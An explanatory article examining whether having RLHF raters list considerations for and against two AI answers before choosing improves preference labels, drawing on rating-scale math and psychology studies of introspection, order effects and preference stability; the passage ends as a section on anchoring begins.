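# Does asking raters to list considerations first improve preference labels?

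## What a preference label is and what listing considerations first means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rater reads a prompt and two candidate answers and records which answer is better. That record is a preference label. Developers collect many labels and train models to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer, so a mistake that raters often make can end up in the model. One remedy is to have raters write down points for and against each answer before they choose.

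Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice is safe to eat after a night on the kitchen counter. Answer A says no in two curt sentences, explaining that some bacteria survive cooking and can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Answer B is longer and friendlier, and says that plenty of people do this and the rice will be fine once it steams. Ordinarily, the rater reads both answers and clicks a button to choose one. Under listing first, the button stays locked until the rater has filled in four boxes with points for and against each answer. The rater might write "gives the reason" for A and "abrupt" against it, then "kind, practical" for B and "ignores the toxin" against it. The choice doesn't have to follow from the list, so a rater who has just noted the toxin can still click B.

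Raters usually mark only which of two responses is better and by how much. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual form as a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", often with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early project used an eight-point scale with no tie, then reduced each rating to A or B before training. Some forms add an optional box for notes, as the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does. Many projects also do not specify the criteria. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), this is because the raters may be experts and the model trained on their choices is supposed to pick up the criteria implicitly.

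How raters read partly shows what they do with this freedom. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters often stopped before the end of the answer they went on to reject, and they re-read the chosen answer more than the rejected one. This looks more like confirming a favourite than comparing two texts, although partial reading was not associated with more disagreement in the study. A mandatory list would at least make raters find something to write about the answer they favour less.

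### From labels to a reward model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe RLHF as three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then use preference labels to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned version.

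*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each training item for a reward model as $(x, y_1, y_2, Z)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $Z$ is 1 or 0 depending on which answer the rater preferred. The rater's list is not included, so unless a project also trains on the written text, listing considerations first can improve the reward model only by changing some of the $Z$s.

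The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, a reward gap of 1 gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%, so roughly three raters in four should pick the better answer. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing. Training finds rewards that make the recorded choices probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out is logistic regression on reward gaps. The rewards measure how answers compare with each other, not whether any of them is correct. Lambert likewise notes that a label marks one answer as better than its rival, though both may be wrong.

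The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably choices follow the gap. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is a coin flip, and when $\beta$ is large, raters almost always choose the better answer. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), if raters label a pair correctly 90% of the time, halving $\beta$ lowers that to 75%.

Listing considerations first might improve labels by raising $\beta$, meaning that raters value the same things as before but make fewer mistakes. But it might also change what raters value while they are choosing, for instance by favouring qualities that are easy to put into words. That would change $r_A$ and $r_B$ themselves, which no value of $\beta$ can describe. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) criticise standard practice on related grounds, because it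 fixes one $\beta$ for all labels and so treats every departure from the true rewards as random.

### Noise and bias

Noise is error with no consistent direction, and bias is error in one direction. In a blog post on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work, Collins relays an example about bathroom scales. A scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, and one that shows a different weight each time is noisy.

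Suppose five raters score the rice answers from +2 (A much better) to −2 (B much better), and the right score is +1. Noisy raters might give +2, 0, +2, +1 and 0. Only one of them is right, but the average is +1. If every rater also favors the longer answer, B, by two points too many, the scores become 0, −2, 0, −1 and −2, and the average is −1. Averaging still cancels the random errors, but it leaves the bias all five raters share, so the panel's average favors the wrong answer.

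The same thing happens with plain A-or-B votes. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. If a shared habit lowers each rater's accuracy to 30%, the majority is right only 16% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone.

Simulated training runs show how differently the two kinds of error behave downstream. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the trend by which training improved with more comparisons survived with a slightly looser fit. Horter and colleagues simulated bias instead. They paired sound answers with answers that showed a known cognitive bias, and let the biased answer win three labels out of four. Before training, their model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time, and after standard training on those labels it did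 so 1.8% of the time. With an even split of labels the figure was 47.9%. (The comparison is a little unfair to bias, since these labels gave the wrong answer an outright majority. A weaker lean would shrink the reward gap without reversing it.)

Whether listing considerations first is worth the extra time depends on whether label errors come from noise or from a bias that raters share. Collecting more labels also reduces noise. If three quick, independent labels are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, so a list that triples the time per label has to raise a single rater's accuracy above 78% to be a better use of that time. More labels don't reduce a shared bias, so even a slow list could be worthwhile if it weakens that bias. Listing could also introduce a shared bias of its own, which adding raters would not remove.

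Random scatter, shared bias and real differences in values are hard to tell apart in real labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that scatter averages out only if it is independent and centred on the right value. They suspect that stress at work shifts many raters the same way, but they do not yet have data to support this. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that in a set of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest, so what looked like noise leaned towards leniency. Some disagreement is not error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) treats much of it as real variety in what people value, which would be lost if a procedure made everyone agree.

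### Five designs that are easy to confuse

"Asking for reasons" covers several procedures, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others. With the rice example they look like this:

| Design | What the rater does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Listing first | Writes own points for and against A and B | Before choosing |
| Fixed criteria | Scores A and B on, say, accuracy, clarity and tone | Before choosing |
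| Quoted rationale | Marks the sentence about the toxin as support for the label | With the label, before or after |
| Supplied considerations | Reads a note that reheating does not destroy the toxin | Before choosing |
| Reasons after | Clicks A, then explains why | After choosing |

The best-known method similar to listing first uses fixed criteria. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes a Mediating Assessments Protocol for executives who face decisions such as an acquisition. The executives assess several factors separately before reaching an overall verdict. In an interview that the NZ Herald carried, Kahneman said one purpose of the protocol was to "delay intuition". Listing first also delays the verdict, but it lets each rater decide what to mention, so one may list the toxin and another only the tone. Fixed criteria give every rater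 the same headings but may leave out the one that matters.

A quoted rationale is easy to check because it ties the label to specific words in the text. It works badly for omissions, since a rater cannot highlight a warning that answer B left out. With supplied considerations, someone other than the rater has identified what matters. If labels improve, the cause may be the information rather than any effort of writing, so the result is weak evidence of how well raters would do if they had to fill four empty boxes themselves.

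Asking raters for reasons after they choose is the design most often mistaken for listing considerations first, because both can produce the same record, a label with some text beside it. A justification written after the choice can't have influenced it, unless the rater expected to write one and so read more carefully. It can also be sincere but wrong about what caused the choice, as in experiments where people defended an answer that the experimenters had secretly swapped for the opposite one.

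### What would make a label better

Liu and colleagues point out that there is typically no correct label for which of two answers to a prompt is better, because careful raters may prefer different things. Researchers therefore use substitutes for a correct label, five of which recur in the experiments on listing considerations.

Agreement between raters is the cheapest. Raw agreement flatters, since two people who click at random on two buttons still match half the time. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews along with its rivals, subtracts what chance would produce:

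$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters match on 70 of 100 pairs and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is $(0.70 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.4$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater picks each side. If both raters click the left-hand answer 80% of the time, they would match on 68% of pairs by chance ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$), and the same 70 matches would give a kappa of only about 0.06.

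Kappa measures how consistently raters agree, not whether their labels are correct. James warns that tight deadlines can inflate agreement by pushing raters towards superficial judgments. AI labellers can also agree without being correct. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025), the models agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

Gold labels are labels from experts or an earlier panel that a project treats as correct. Agreement with them is closer to what most people mean by quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a project that had a more expert team label 210 items to create gold labels, and that also used attention checks and an agreement score. But gold labels are human labels too. When people without AI tools relabelled the gold set of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), they matched it only 81% of the time on one group of tasks and 76% on another.

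Researchers can measure a label's stability without an outside authority by showing a rater the same pair again later and checking whether they prefer the same answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten raters after three days, and they picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. This leaves a lot of room for a list of considerations to help, if it helps at all, though ten raters is a small group. Ghafouri and colleagues report a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also point out that repetition can't reveal when raters interpret the question differently, since one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean supportive can both be perfectly consistent.

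Later satisfaction measures whether people are still happy with their choice after living with it. The measure comes from psychology, where listing reasons changed what people chose in an experiment with jams, though that change alone doesn't show that they chose better.

The quality of the trained model is the measure closest to the purpose of collecting labels. Liu and colleagues call it a delayed and noisy proxy for any one rater's work, because developers pool labels from many raters and often mix in other data. Testing a labelling form this way is expensive because it requires training two models that differ only in the form used to collect their labels.

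A method can easily gain on one of these measures and lose on another. Imagine two hurried raters who always click the longer answer, in a set where the longer answer is better 60% of the time. They agree on every pair, would repeat every choice next week, and match the gold labels 60% of the time. If listing considerations makes them read properly, so that each is independently right 80% of the time, their match with gold rises by 20 points but their agreement falls from 100% to 68%. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found something similar in simulation, where a more accurate AI labeller agreed less with human labellers when they shared a bias that it lacked. Conversely, a list that steers everyone towards the same few easily stated points would raise agreement, and probably stability, whether or not those points are what makes an answer good.

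## Jams, courses and posters: listing reasons changed what people chose

The best-known evidence that listing reasons can spoil a judgment is a study of strawberry jam. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five brands. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university major, so both groups spent time writing. According to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, the jams had come 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 in a Consumer Reports ranking by seven trained tasters.

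Jam ratings from students who wrote about their majors had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote about the jams (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). Both figures appear in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Newell and Shanks, who dispute the usual interpretation of the study.

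In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses for the following semester. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the courses made choices that matched "expert opinion" less well than a control group's did. The study based expert opinion on student evaluations of the courses, as Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) explain in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. Those evaluations may be a better guide for someone choosing a course than a professional's view.

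### Rating every attribute of every course

Another group of students in the course experiment rated how much each piece of information about every course influenced their decision, a task closer to filling in a scoring rubric. This did more harm than analysing reasons, according to Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*

Wilson and Schooler explain the effects of the two procedures differently. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to the wrong criteria. Rating everything makes their judgments more moderate, because they find that every course has strengths and weaknesses, and the courses start to seem alike.

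If a long form halves the reward gap a rater perceives between two answers, from 2 to 1, the rater's chance of picking the better one drops from 88% to 73%. More preference labels can make up for that drop, but they won't help if a list reverses the gap by pointing raters towards the wrong criteria.

The course task is an imperfect model of a rubric because students rated how much each fact influenced them, whereas raters using a rubric judge how well an answer meets each criterion. The students also had to combine everything in their heads. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, cites forecasting studies in which judging the parts of a problem separately and then combining them by a rule was more accurate than estimating the answer directly. So leaving raters to combine the parts themselves may cause more of the trouble than having them score each part.

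### Posters chosen and regretted

If the students simply liked different jams than the experts did, their ratings weren't wrong. Wilson and colleagues concede this, and in their 1993 experiment they instead judged people's choices by how satisfied those people were later.

Forty-three female undergraduates were each shown five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and had been popular in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had been much less popular. One of these was a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The other 21 wrote about their major, their choice of university and their career plans. The experimenter told the first group that their notes were only for organising their thoughts, and threw the notes in a trash can before the women rated the posters.

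She then announced that each woman could take a poster home, and left the room. The posters in the bins were rolled up with only their blank sides showing, so she couldn't tell who had taken which. Twenty of the 21 controls (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 women who had listed reasons (64%). At the controls' rate, about 21 of those 22 would have taken a painting, so the difference is about seven people.

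About 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of the women by phone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would want for it. On a scale combining their answers, with an average of zero, the controls scored 0.26 and the listers −0.26. On the day of the choice, though, the listers had rated the poster they went on to take slightly higher than the controls had rated theirs.

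### How a list could change a preference

Wilson and colleagues start from the idea that people often weigh features well enough to satisfy themselves without knowing how much weight they give each one. When asked for reasons, people give ones that are easy to recall and sound plausible, which may not be the ones that shaped their preference (a point from earlier work by Nisbett and Wilson). Features that are easy to put into words then gain weight at the expense of the others. The preference shifts to fit the listed reasons, and a choice made straight afterwards reflects that shift. People don't keep analysing a poster once it is on their wall, so the old weighting returns and they regret the choice.

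Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose a woman scores the Monet 9 for atmosphere and 3 for wit, and the cat poster 3 for atmosphere and 9 for wit. She normally gives atmosphere 80% of the weight, so the Monet gets $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 3 = 7.8$ and the cat gets 4.2. Because wit is easier to write about, listing her reasons raises its weight from 20% to 60%. The Monet now gets 5.4 and the cat 6.6, so she chooses the cat. A few weeks later her weights are back to normal, and she scores the cat at 4.2 again.

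The women's written reasons fit the first part of this account. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting, even though the controls overwhelmingly preferred the paintings. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated 0.93, on average, with her later ratings. The gap between a woman's highest and lowest rating was about the same in both conditions, so the ratings didn't bunch together the way they do in the account of the rate-everything group.

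The evidence that the old weighting returns is weaker. Listers who took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, at −0.45, as the account predicts, but there were only six of them. Listers who took a painting scored −0.10, against 0.23 for controls who took one. The account doesn't obviously explain this gap, because these women apparently made the choice they would have made anyway. Perhaps listing reasons led some of them to switch from one painting to the other, or perhaps it lowers satisfaction even when it doesn't change the choice, but the study is too small to tell.

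For preference labels, the shift in how people weigh features is more worrying than the regret, because raters will share the error if the same features are easy for everyone to name. Raters also choose at the worst time, just after finishing the list. They don't experience the consequences of their choice, so the data never includes a later change of mind.

### Why knowing the subject might protect a rater

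According to Wilson and colleagues, people who know a subject well tend to hold beliefs about it that support the same attitude, so whichever ones they list will imply roughly the attitude they already had. Novices hold more mixed beliefs, and the few they list can easily suggest a different attitude.

They tested this by splitting the women according to how many art courses they had taken. Here are the average ratings on the nine-point scale:

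| Art courses | Posters | Controls | Listers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Paintings | 7.39 | 5.56 |
| Few | Humorous | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| Many | Paintings | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| Many | Humorous | 4.17 | 4.97 |

Listing reasons reversed the novices' order of preference, but not that of women who had studied more art. Later satisfaction showed a similar pattern. Among novices it was 0.21 for controls and −0.54 for listers, while among the other women it was 0.14 for controls and −0.02 for listers. However, the tests of whether art knowledge changed the effect did not reach significance for ratings or satisfaction, and knowledge made no detectable difference to which poster people took. The first eight women did not receive the question about art courses, which further reduced an already small sample.

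Medicine offers some separate support. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) describes an experiment by Mamede and colleagues in which doctors used a structured tool to diagnose complex cases. Compared with answering immediately, experts were 50% more accurate with the tool, while novices were less accurate. The reason is probably different from the one for the posters. Structure helps people use facts they already have, and the novices didn't have them. In either case, a project that asks raters for lists should consider whether they know the subject.

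### How well the finding holds up

In The MIT Press Reader's extract, Newell and Shanks note that the jam students' reasons closely matched their ratings. They read this as evidence that the students knew what their judgments were based on, even if the experts based theirs on something else. They also suspect that students who thought someone might check for consistency made their ratings fit their reasons. Another problem is that most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have relied on whatever was easiest to remember. In an early version, five students wrote about each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but that sample is too small to show much.

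The poster experiment answers part of this. The women wrote with the posters in front of them, so poor memory is an unlikely explanation. They also saw their notes go in the trash and then chose in private, though they may still have wanted to be consistent in their own eyes. Raters of AI answers would also have the texts in front of them while writing. But a labelling project would normally keep the list next to the label, so the pressure to make the two agree could be stronger than with the posters.

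Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the jam, course or poster experiment, or a meta-analysis of how listing reasons affects choices. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel restaged the jam tasting for the JoVE video, but as a teaching demonstration. The meta-analyses cited in discussions of "thinking too much" mostly concern a different claim, that people choose better after a few minutes of distraction. The evidence for that claim has turned out to be weak, but we can infer little from this about the effects of listing reasons.

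A few related experiments exist, with mixed results. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that explicit reasoning made judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. Hogarth explains that the intuitive task was judging how much people would like certain advertisements, and the analytic one was estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. He counts the advertisement result as a replication of Wilson and Schooler. He also cites work in which decision aids that made people state their reasons left them more satisfied with their choices, the opposite of the poster result.

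Thorsteinson and Withrow ran the experiment closest to listing first, and they found no effect. They showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, one at a time for four seconds each. One group then spent four minutes writing reasons for liking and disliking each apartment before rating them. The other three groups rated the apartments immediately, after thinking without writing, or after a distracting task. All four groups told the best apartment from the worst about equally well. Overall, the best averaged 7.04 out of 9 and the worst 4.54. They suggest that listing reasons did no harm because the students had only read descriptions. Visiting an apartment leaves impressions that are hard to put into words, and a list might push those aside.

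In their second experiment, students who took notes while facts about four cars appeared on a screen chose the best car 71% of the time, compared with 49% for those who only thought about the cars afterwards. Memory probably explains much of this difference, and a rater who can scroll back to an answer has less need of notes. The scoring may also have favoured note-takers, because the "best" car was the one with the most good points, and a list makes points easy to count. Counting is a poor way to choose when one point matters far more than the others.

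### Taste and checking in an AI answer

Tone and style are the parts of an AI answer most like the posters. A reader can feel that a reply is condescending without being able to say which phrase made it so. If asked to list considerations in an empty box, the same reader might write "well organised" or "uses headings", which are easy to see and defend, and those qualities could then count for too much. This problem remains even though an AI answer is text. The students in the experiment read descriptions of apartments they never saw, whereas someone reading an AI answer experiences its tone directly.

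Judging facts or code is more like estimating the length of the Amazon than choosing a jam or a poster. A rater can easily write "the function fails on an empty list", and that failure is what makes the answer bad. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about can openers. They argue that there are few plausible reasons for liking one, and that these are probably the real reasons.

Some tasks have a correct answer that raters can't check. Thorsteinson and Withrow mention an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which people who thought about their reasons predicted the winners of college basketball games less well than people who went with their gut. Nobody can look up the winner beforehand, and a good guess combines many cues that are hard to separate. Judging whether advice will work out for a user may be more like predicting a game than testing code. Listing considerations looks most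 promising where the deciding feature is easy to state and the rater can verify it on the spot, so it would be a mistake to divide prompts simply into subjective and objective ones.

Many pairs of answers involve both kinds of judgment. In the rice example, listing considerations led the rater to write down the toxin, but only because the rater understood why it mattered. The list had one point for and one against the correct answer, A, and two for and one against the friendlier answer, B, so a rater who counts points will choose B.

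## Candidates and political opinions: whether reasons first make answers steadier

In Wilson and Schooler's jam and course experiments, analysing reasons moved people's judgments away from an outside standard. Listing considerations first could still help by making answers steadier. A steady rater prefers the same answer whichever one comes first, and would choose it again next month. Steadier raters aren't necessarily more accurate, but if a rater's choice flips with the order of the answers, at most one of the two choices can be right. Research on student candidates, political opinions and moral dilemmas had no answer key, so it is better evidence about steadiness than about accuracy.

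### The second option's features count for more

Suppose a student compares two candidates for student government. Both are friendly and hard-working, but Kim misses meetings and Lee interrupts people. The student reads about Kim first and then checks Lee's description against Kim's. The shared virtues cancel out, and Lee's interrupting stands out because it is new. Kim's missed meetings get less attention, so Kim tends to win. If the candidates shared their faults and differed in their virtues, Lee's virtues would stand out and Lee would tend to win. Psychologists call this a direction-of-comparison effect.

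Suppose each fault should lower a candidate's score by 2 points, but the student gives the fault read first half its proper weight and the fault read second one and a half times its proper weight. If the student reads about Kim first, Kim loses 1 point and Lee loses 3. If the student reads about Lee first, the losses are swapped, though neither candidate has changed.

*Reasons for the Referent* (Hodges, 1998) reports two studies testing whether listing reasons weakens the direction-of-comparison effect. College-aged participants compared student government candidates or courses that shared good features and had different bad ones, or the reverse. The effect was smaller among participants who listed reasons for their feelings about the options before rating them. Based on what these participants wrote, Hodges suggests that they evaluated each option more as a whole and considered the unique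 features of both, whereas people normally concentrate on the unique features of the second.

The effect seems real. Chang (2024), in *Choosing the Hard Way*, found it again when 435 college students rated two similar restaurants, but did not replicate a related effect, in which people ignore features the options share. The experiment tested the influence of price and of people's drive to find the best option. It didn't test whether giving reasons first reduces the effect, so there is less evidence that reasons help than that the effect exists.

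Pairs of AI answers resemble Hodges's candidates. Two answers to one prompt usually have a lot in common, and the rater has to read one of them first. A form with boxes for both answers sends the rater back to the first answer's own strengths and faults. How much this is worth depends on how the project arranges its pairs. If every rater sees A first, the effect is a shared bias. If the project shuffles the order for each rater, which costs almost nothing, the effect turns into noise, and a list would only reduce the number of labels needed. (The order in which raters answer separate questions about one text is a different problem, which researchers have studied in hate-speech labelling.)

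### Opinions assembled while answering

Order can matter this much because people often have no finished preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists later found that people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher. The usual explanation is that people construct a preference when asked, using whatever seems relevant at that moment.

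The political scientist John Zaller proposed a model of how they do this. A person holds many considerations about an issue, some for and some against, and when asked for an opinion draws a few of them and averages. If the considerations have variance $\sigma^2$ and the person draws $J$ of them, the variance of the stated opinion $V$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}$$

Drawing four considerations instead of one therefore halves the typical swing (the standard deviation) from one occasion to the next. This is probably the best theoretical argument for listing considerations first. A hurried rater of the rice answers might think of the friendly tone on Monday and the toxin on Thursday, and choose differently each time. If making a list leads the rater to think of both on both days, the choice should vary less.

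There are two reasons to doubt that a list works this way. First, Wilson et al. (1995) hypothesised in *Effects of Introspecting About Reasons* that analysing reasons focuses people on the thoughts most accessible in memory. If the same few thoughts always come up, a list would make answers steadier without making them more balanced, and if different thoughts come up each day, it might not even make them steadier. Second, reasons may not produce the opinion at all. Some psychologists think people usually react first and then find reasons to justify the reaction. If so, a list would consist of rationalizations and would leave the choice roughly unchanged or push it further in the same direction.

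### Reasons before six political questions

Zaller and Stanley Feldman ran an early test in a 1987 survey. Before giving an opinion, some respondents said what kinds of things came to mind about the issue. Their answers were slightly less stable over time than other respondents' answers, though the difference was not significant. Their answers were more consistent across issues only among the politically sophisticated. The survey had 450 respondents, 357 of whom answered the second round, and it offered the two groups different response options. Zaller did not consider it an adequate test.

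Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, ran a much larger experiment. In January 2022, 3,010 people in the UK gave their positions on four issues drawn from a set of six: unemployment support, the higher rate of income tax, the minimum wage, zero-hours contracts, transgender rights and offensive speech. A random half first wrote down the reasons for their position, with instructions to "think very carefully" and give as many reasons as possible. They then picked one of five positions, such as a tax rate. The other half read the same introduction and picked a position without writing reasons first. In May and June, 2,545 of these people answered again under the same conditions, and 1,438 new people took the survey for the first time.

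If Zaller's model is right, people who write reasons should give steadier answers over time. Their answers to different issues should also fit together better, since random swings hide real connections between opinions. And they should disagree less with each other, because averaging over more considerations produces fewer extreme answers. Here is how the people who wrote reasons differed from those who didn't, with 95% confidence intervals:

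| Prediction | Measure | January sample, first survey | January sample, second survey | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier over time | Correlation between a person's two answers | n/a | +0.007 (−0.039 to 0.049) | n/a |
| More consistent across issues | Average correlation between issues | +0.086 (0.013 to 0.149) | +0.100 (0.019 to 0.175) | +0.005 (−0.067 to 0.090) |
| Less polarized | Average distance from the mean answer | 0.000 (−0.029 to 0.033) | +0.016 (−0.024 to 0.051) | +0.024 (−0.019 to 0.073) |

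The estimated effect on steadiness is close to zero and fairly precise. If people changed their answers only because they drew a different random sample of considerations each time, and writing reasons doubled the number they drew, a correlation of 0.5 between the two surveys would rise to 0.67, and one of 0.8 to 0.89. Both gains are well above 0.049, the top of the interval.

Consistency across issues improved in the January sample but not in the new one. Blumenau had predicted the biggest gains for pairs of issues that share reasons, such as the minimum wage and zero-hours contracts, but those pairs showed no clear gain in either sample. Polarization didn't fall in any of the three comparisons.

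People probably didn't ignore the task. Those who gave reasons typically spent 69 seconds on an issue before the question about their position, compared with 6 seconds for the others, and they typically wrote between 15 and 22 words. The findings were the same among those who spent longest on their reasons, and people who follow politics closely responded much like those who don't. Giving reasons also didn't move opinions noticeably to the left or right on average, which is mildly reassuring because listing reasons pushed choices in one direction in the poster experiment. But the extra minute per question brought no improvement on any of these measures.

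How far this applies to preference labels depends on what people wrote. Blumenau asked for reasons that supported the respondent's own view, and someone who is told to defend a view has probably already picked one. Writing the reasons before recording an answer may therefore have worked more like giving them afterwards. The experiment didn't test a form where people must also list points against their favourite. Many respondents would also have had opinions about tax for years, whereas a rater is usually seeing both AI answers for the first time. The experiment is good evidence against asking raters "why do you prefer this one?" before they click, but weaker evidence against giving them four boxes for points for and against.

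### Moral dilemmas

The average answer can stay the same even when people change what they weigh. Someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five may be following the norm against killing, or may dislike taking action. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) used 48 dilemmas to separate these possibilities. The dilemmas differed in the costs and benefits of acting, and in whether a moral norm forbade the action ("do not lie") or called for it ("help those in need"). The researchers estimated each person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and general preference for acting or not acting from the pattern of their judgments.

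Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes the three experiments, which had 165, 249 and 503 participants. In each one, some people thought about reasons for their responses and others relied on their intuitions. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences only in the second. It increased the preference for acting in the first experiment, decreased it in the second and didn't change it in the third. It had no discernible effect on the traditional measure, which pits the greater good against the norm.

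The increase in sensitivity to norms seems to come from thinking about reasons in particular. In the third experiment, another group reflected on their intuitions before answering and didn't show the same increase. Differences in response time didn't consistently explain the result either. By contrast, the research that *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews links cognitive reflection in general to greater sensitivity to both norms and consequences.

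These experiments didn't measure steadiness over time or accuracy, and participants thought about their reasons without having to list points for and against. Still, the result resembles the explanation of the poster findings, in which features that are easy to put into words gain weight. "It's wrong to lie" is very easy to put into words, but the researchers didn't control which reasons people thought of, so this explanation is a guess. If the same thing happens with AI answers, raters who list considerations might mark down an answer that tells a kind lie more often than raters who don't. The reward model would then learn a different trade-off, which only some developers would welcome, and those who checked only agreement between raters could miss the change.

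### Testing raters for steadiness

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They propose testing whether a rater scores the same item similarly on another day, whether the score stays similar when the wording changes, whether the preference stays the same when the order changes, and whether answers to different items involving the same value are consistent.

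The wording check on PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, compared the same rater's scores for two prompts with equivalent meanings. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

They checked consistency over time using PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers. They found 44 cases in which a rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by likely cause. In 25 cases, the exchange, such as a simple greeting, gave little basis for any preference. In 14, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference differently each time. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it can look either balanced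 or evasive. Listing considerations first might help here by bringing both readings to mind each time. For a greeting, it would just make the rater invent points, and a "no preference" button would be more useful.

Inconsistent raters can also change a dataset's verdicts. In PluriHarms, they tended to give lower harm scores, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, since removing many raters at random would also flip some close votes. A rater who scores nearly everything 100 also has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for strict raters. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely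 predicted who would be inconsistent, so a project can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

A project could test listing considerations directly with the same kind of check. It would randomly assign raters to a form with or without the list, then show them some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Suppose a rater picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, independently. The chance of making the same choice twice is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If $p$ is 0.8, this is 68%, the repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If a list raised $p$ to 0.9, the repeat rate would be 82%. To have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a project would need about 150 repeated pairs in each group, or somewhat more if each rater contributes several pairs.

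Memory could spoil the test, because people who wrote a list may remember it and repeat their choice for that reason alone. It's hard to say how long a project should wait before asking again. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one study in which a constructed preference lasted for years and another in which it faded within minutes. Even if memory didn't affect the result, the test would only show how reliably raters pick their own usual favourite. If that favourite is the friendly, wrong answer about the rice, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 means the rater picks the wrong answer more often.

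## Car prices and other anchors: listing reasons against the first impression

Even a consistent rater can be biased by anchoring, the pull of a first number, answer or impression on a later judgment. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below a number that supposedly came from a wheel of fortune, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who got a high number, such as 65%, estimated 45% on average, while those who got a low one, such as 10%, estimated 25%.

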